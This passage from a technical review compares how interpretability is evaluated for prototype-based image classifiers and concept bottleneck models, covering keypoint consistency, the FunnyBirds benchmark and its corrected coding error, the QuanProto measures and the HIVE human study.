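| 4 | Beak, forehead | Beak, forehead |
| 5 | Wing | Tail |

The beak is in the box in four of the five images, or exactly 80%, so the prototype is consistent. If the model had only one other prototype, and no part was in that prototype's box more than three times, the model's consistency score would be 50%. The lists for images 1, 3 and 4 stay the same, so the prototype in the table has a stability of 60%. Losing the throat in image 2 lowers stability as much as jumping from the wing to the tail in image 5, although the box could lose the throat by shifting a few pixels.

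These scores probably favour head prototypes, because the box covers almost a third of the width of a 224-pixel-wide photograph and several keypoints lie close together on a bird's head. Leg prototypes are also at a disadvantage because the formula counts every test image, including those in which the legs are hidden.

The next table shows results for CUB with a ResNet-34.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
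|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |
| ProtoPNet with borrowed changes | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3% |
| The same with two new modules | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

By this measure, about 85% of ProtoPNet's prototypes do not stand for a single body part. The last two rows are Huang and colleagues' own models. The borrowed changes are TesNet's dot product, an orthogonality loss from Deformable ProtoPNet and different training settings. One new module makes the layout of the last feature map resemble that of an earlier layer, whose cells depend on smaller areas of the image. The other new module makes each class score depend only on that class's prototypes.

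The final model's consistency is 55.5 points higher than ProtoPNet's, but the borrowed changes account for 37.8 of those points, or about two thirds. On the other four backbones, their share is between 52% and 69%. Much of the improvement came from the similarity measure and the training settings, as it did for accuracy in the retuning study by Willard and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more accurate prototype models are also more interpretable. This is broadly true of different models on the same backbone, but not when only the backbone changes. For example, ProtoPNet has its highest consistency score (31.6) on VGG-19, where its accuracy (78.0%) ties for its lowest. Both interpretability scores also rely on the enlarged heat map, so they measure whether the highlighted place is consistent, but not whether the model used the pixels there.

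### An unfair test and a coding error

The FunnyBirds benchmark avoids this limitation by letting researchers delete one part of a bird and measure how much the model's score for the correct species drops. Its computer-generated birds belong to 50 species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Some training images also have missing parts, so incomplete birds are not new to the model during testing.

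The benchmark's "single deletion" score compares two rankings of the parts, one by their importance in the explanation and the other by the actual drop in the class score. If ρ is the average rank correlation between them, then:

single deletion = ½ + ½ρ

A score of 1 means that the rankings agree, 0.5 that they are unrelated and 0 that one is the reverse of the other.

For most methods, the benchmark calculated each part's importance from an attribution map, which has a separate value for every pixel. For ProtoPNet, it instead drew a box around each match and filled the whole box with the highest value. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) shows a box that covers almost an entire bird. The boxes gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity maps gave them 0.

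They therefore added up ProtoPNet's similarity maps instead, each multiplied by its prototype's weight, and initially reported that the single deletion score rose from 0.24 to 0.73. After their paper was accepted, they found a serious error in the benchmark's own code. Their erratum gives new results for the benchmark's original ProtoPNet:

| Measure | Original code, boxes | Corrected code, boxes | Corrected code, similarity maps |
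|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Controlled data check | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The original single deletion score corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, meaning that the parts ProtoPNet highlighted most tended to matter least. Correcting the code changes this correlation to 0.50, and using similarity maps raises it to 0.66. The score itself rises by 0.59 in total, with 0.51 coming from the code correction and 0.08 from the maps.

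Opłatek and colleagues say their conclusions hold, but this is true only of the direction of each change, not its size. The boxes were still unfair to ProtoPNet on this measure, but the coding error lowered its score far more. Any ranking that relied on the 0.24 greatly underestimated ProtoPNet.

Boxes can also raise ProtoPNet's scores. The last three measures in the table are higher when an explanation includes the parts that matter, and a box around the whole bird includes all of them. Similarity maps lower these scores because they mark fewer parts as important. The initial paper exaggerated this effect too. It reported a drop from 0.91 to 0.40 in the preservation check, but the corrected score was 0.84.

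The backbone may matter more than the type of map. In Opłatek and colleagues' own models, the single deletion score was 0.73 with ResNet-50, but 0.48 with VGG-19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169, about what unrelated rankings would give. VGG-19 came first on target sensitivity, however. These figures are only a rough guide because they predate the erratum, which replaced the ResNet-50 results.

### How rankings change with the measure

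Schlinge and colleagues combined many such tests in QuanProto, a library with 22 measures, 13 of them new to prototype models. They applied it to their retuned versions of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Besides images of birds and cars, they used NICO, a set of animal photographs with different backgrounds in training and testing, and AWA2, where a model must name an animal's visible attributes, such as stripes. The table shows some of the results.

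| Measure | Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cars | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | NICO | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy | AWA2 | 43.9% | 46.3% | 62.4% |
| Prototypes in the model | Cars | 1,960 | 201 | 514 |
| Prototypes in the model | NICO | 50 | 50 | 214 |
| Prototypes active per image | Cars | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| Prototypes active per image | NICO | 16 | 3 | 71 |
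| Change in similarity after altering the image | CUB | 16.9% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Change in a prototype's rank after altering the image | CUB | 10.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

PIP-Net is the most accurate on all four datasets. ProtoPool is more accurate than ProtoPNet on cars and AWA2, less accurate on birds, and level with it on NICO. PIP-Net activates the fewest prototypes on cars but by far the most on NICO, where the other two models had only 50 prototypes for ten kinds of animal. The best model for a user who wants short explanations therefore depends on the dataset.

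The last two rows measure robustness. Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the colours of each image, blurred and compressed it, and added noise. ProtoPNet's similarities changed much less than ProtoPool's, but its prototypes moved further in the ranking. Both results depend partly on how the models are designed. ProtoPNet has about ten times as many prototypes, so a prototype can drop more places. ProtoPool scores a prototype by its highest similarity minus its average, which makes relative changes larger. If a prototype's highest similarity falls from 5 to 4.5 while its average stays at 4, ProtoPNet's score falls by 10% and ProtoPool's by 50%.

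PIP-Net's robustness is less surprising, because its alignment loss rewards robustness directly. It also gets a perfect score for keeping prototypes apart on birds, cars and NICO, but its softmax is designed to encourage this. These scores show that the design achieves its technical aims, but they don't show that people can recognise the prototypes. When Schlinge and colleagues measured consistency with body parts on CUB, all three models scored low. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others, but ProtoPNet's highlighted regions included the least background.

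ProtoPNet's automatic removal of background prototypes also worked less well than Chen and colleagues had suggested. It deleted 9% of the prototypes on cars, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and left the overlap with the background on CUB almost unchanged.

PIP-Net's accuracy and size figures have a standard deviation of exactly zero over four runs on each dataset in the table. This is implausible for models trained on different parts of the data, especially as other measures of PIP-Net vary. Its 18.5-point lead over ProtoPNet on AWA2 is probably too large to come from variation between runs, but readers need the true standard deviation to judge its 1.4-point lead on NICO.

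### What people make of the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on nearly 1,000 people. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with BagNet and Grad-CAM, which explain predictions with heat maps. The main tests used birds because most participants could not identify the species themselves. These tests also left out the species names.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching patch. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions with explanations and had to pick the correct one. This task made it possible to compare kinds of explanation and harder for participants to accept whatever they saw.

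Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task, they picked the right answer only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These headline figures cover more than ProtoPNet. For both prototype models, Kim and colleagues found that the model's similarity scores differed from people's judgments of similarity.

Even so, participants preferred a model with explanations. On average, they would switch to one without explanations only if it were 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate, depending on the setting. If people also believe most explanations of wrong predictions, this preference could lead them to choose a less accurate model without becoming better at catching its mistakes.

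The study had to simplify the prototype models. ProtoPNet's full explanation has ten prototypes with heat maps, scores and weights, but participants saw mainly the matching patches. The ProtoTree had 511 decision points and up to ten steps per prediction, and participants made only the last two decisions. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether people could follow the full explanations, which the researchers' pilot studies suggested were overwhelming.

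*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate vague qualities such as similarity inconsistently. It also criticises HIVE for hiding the similarity scores and sorting prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. The objection to ratings is reasonable, but it does not apply to the distinction task, where each answer is right or wrong. Hiding the scores in that task also prevents participants from picking the prediction with the highest total without looking at the matches.

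### Measures that work for both families

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* applies the keypoint test to concept models. It finds that earlier CBMs often predict a concept from the wrong part of the image, and suggests that average pooling is the cause. Many CBMs average all cells of the feature map into one vector before predicting the concepts. On a 7 by 7 grid, a single cell with evidence of a red crown contributes only 1/49 of that average, and the average doesn't show which cell the evidence came from.

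The paper's model therefore puts a layer of prototypes between the feature map and the concepts. Each prototype responds to a particular place in the image, and the concept predictor combines the prototypes' similarity scores. For "wing colour" to depend on the wing, the wing prototypes must respond to the wing, and the concept predictor must give them the largest positive weights. Two added modules address the first requirement by aligning feature maps across layers and across images, and a third addresses the weights.

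Keypoints can thus test both families, but the test is stricter for concepts. A prototype has no name, so Huang and colleagues can check only whether it consistently responds to one part. A concept's name identifies the part it should depend on, so a "tail colour" score that always responds to the bird's head is wrong even though it is consistent. Saralajew and colleagues found many scores of this kind.

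Deleting or blurring a part is a better test to use on both kinds of model, because it doesn't need a heat map of the regions the model used. Researchers can delete a bird's tail and measure the effect on a concept score, a prototype similarity or the predicted species. As with the blurring test on CEM, the comparison should use the rank or relative size of the effects within each model. Sacha and colleagues' test could also work for concept scores, but its results would depend on the method used to draw the region, as the grounding scores in CBM-Bench do.

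HIVE's distinction task can also be used with both families, since participants only have to choose between predictions. It measures whether explanations help people spot errors, and a model's explanations could fail to do this even if every prototype and concept responded to the right place. Leakage scores and simulated interventions are harder to use with both families because they require true values for named concepts, which most prototype models don't have.
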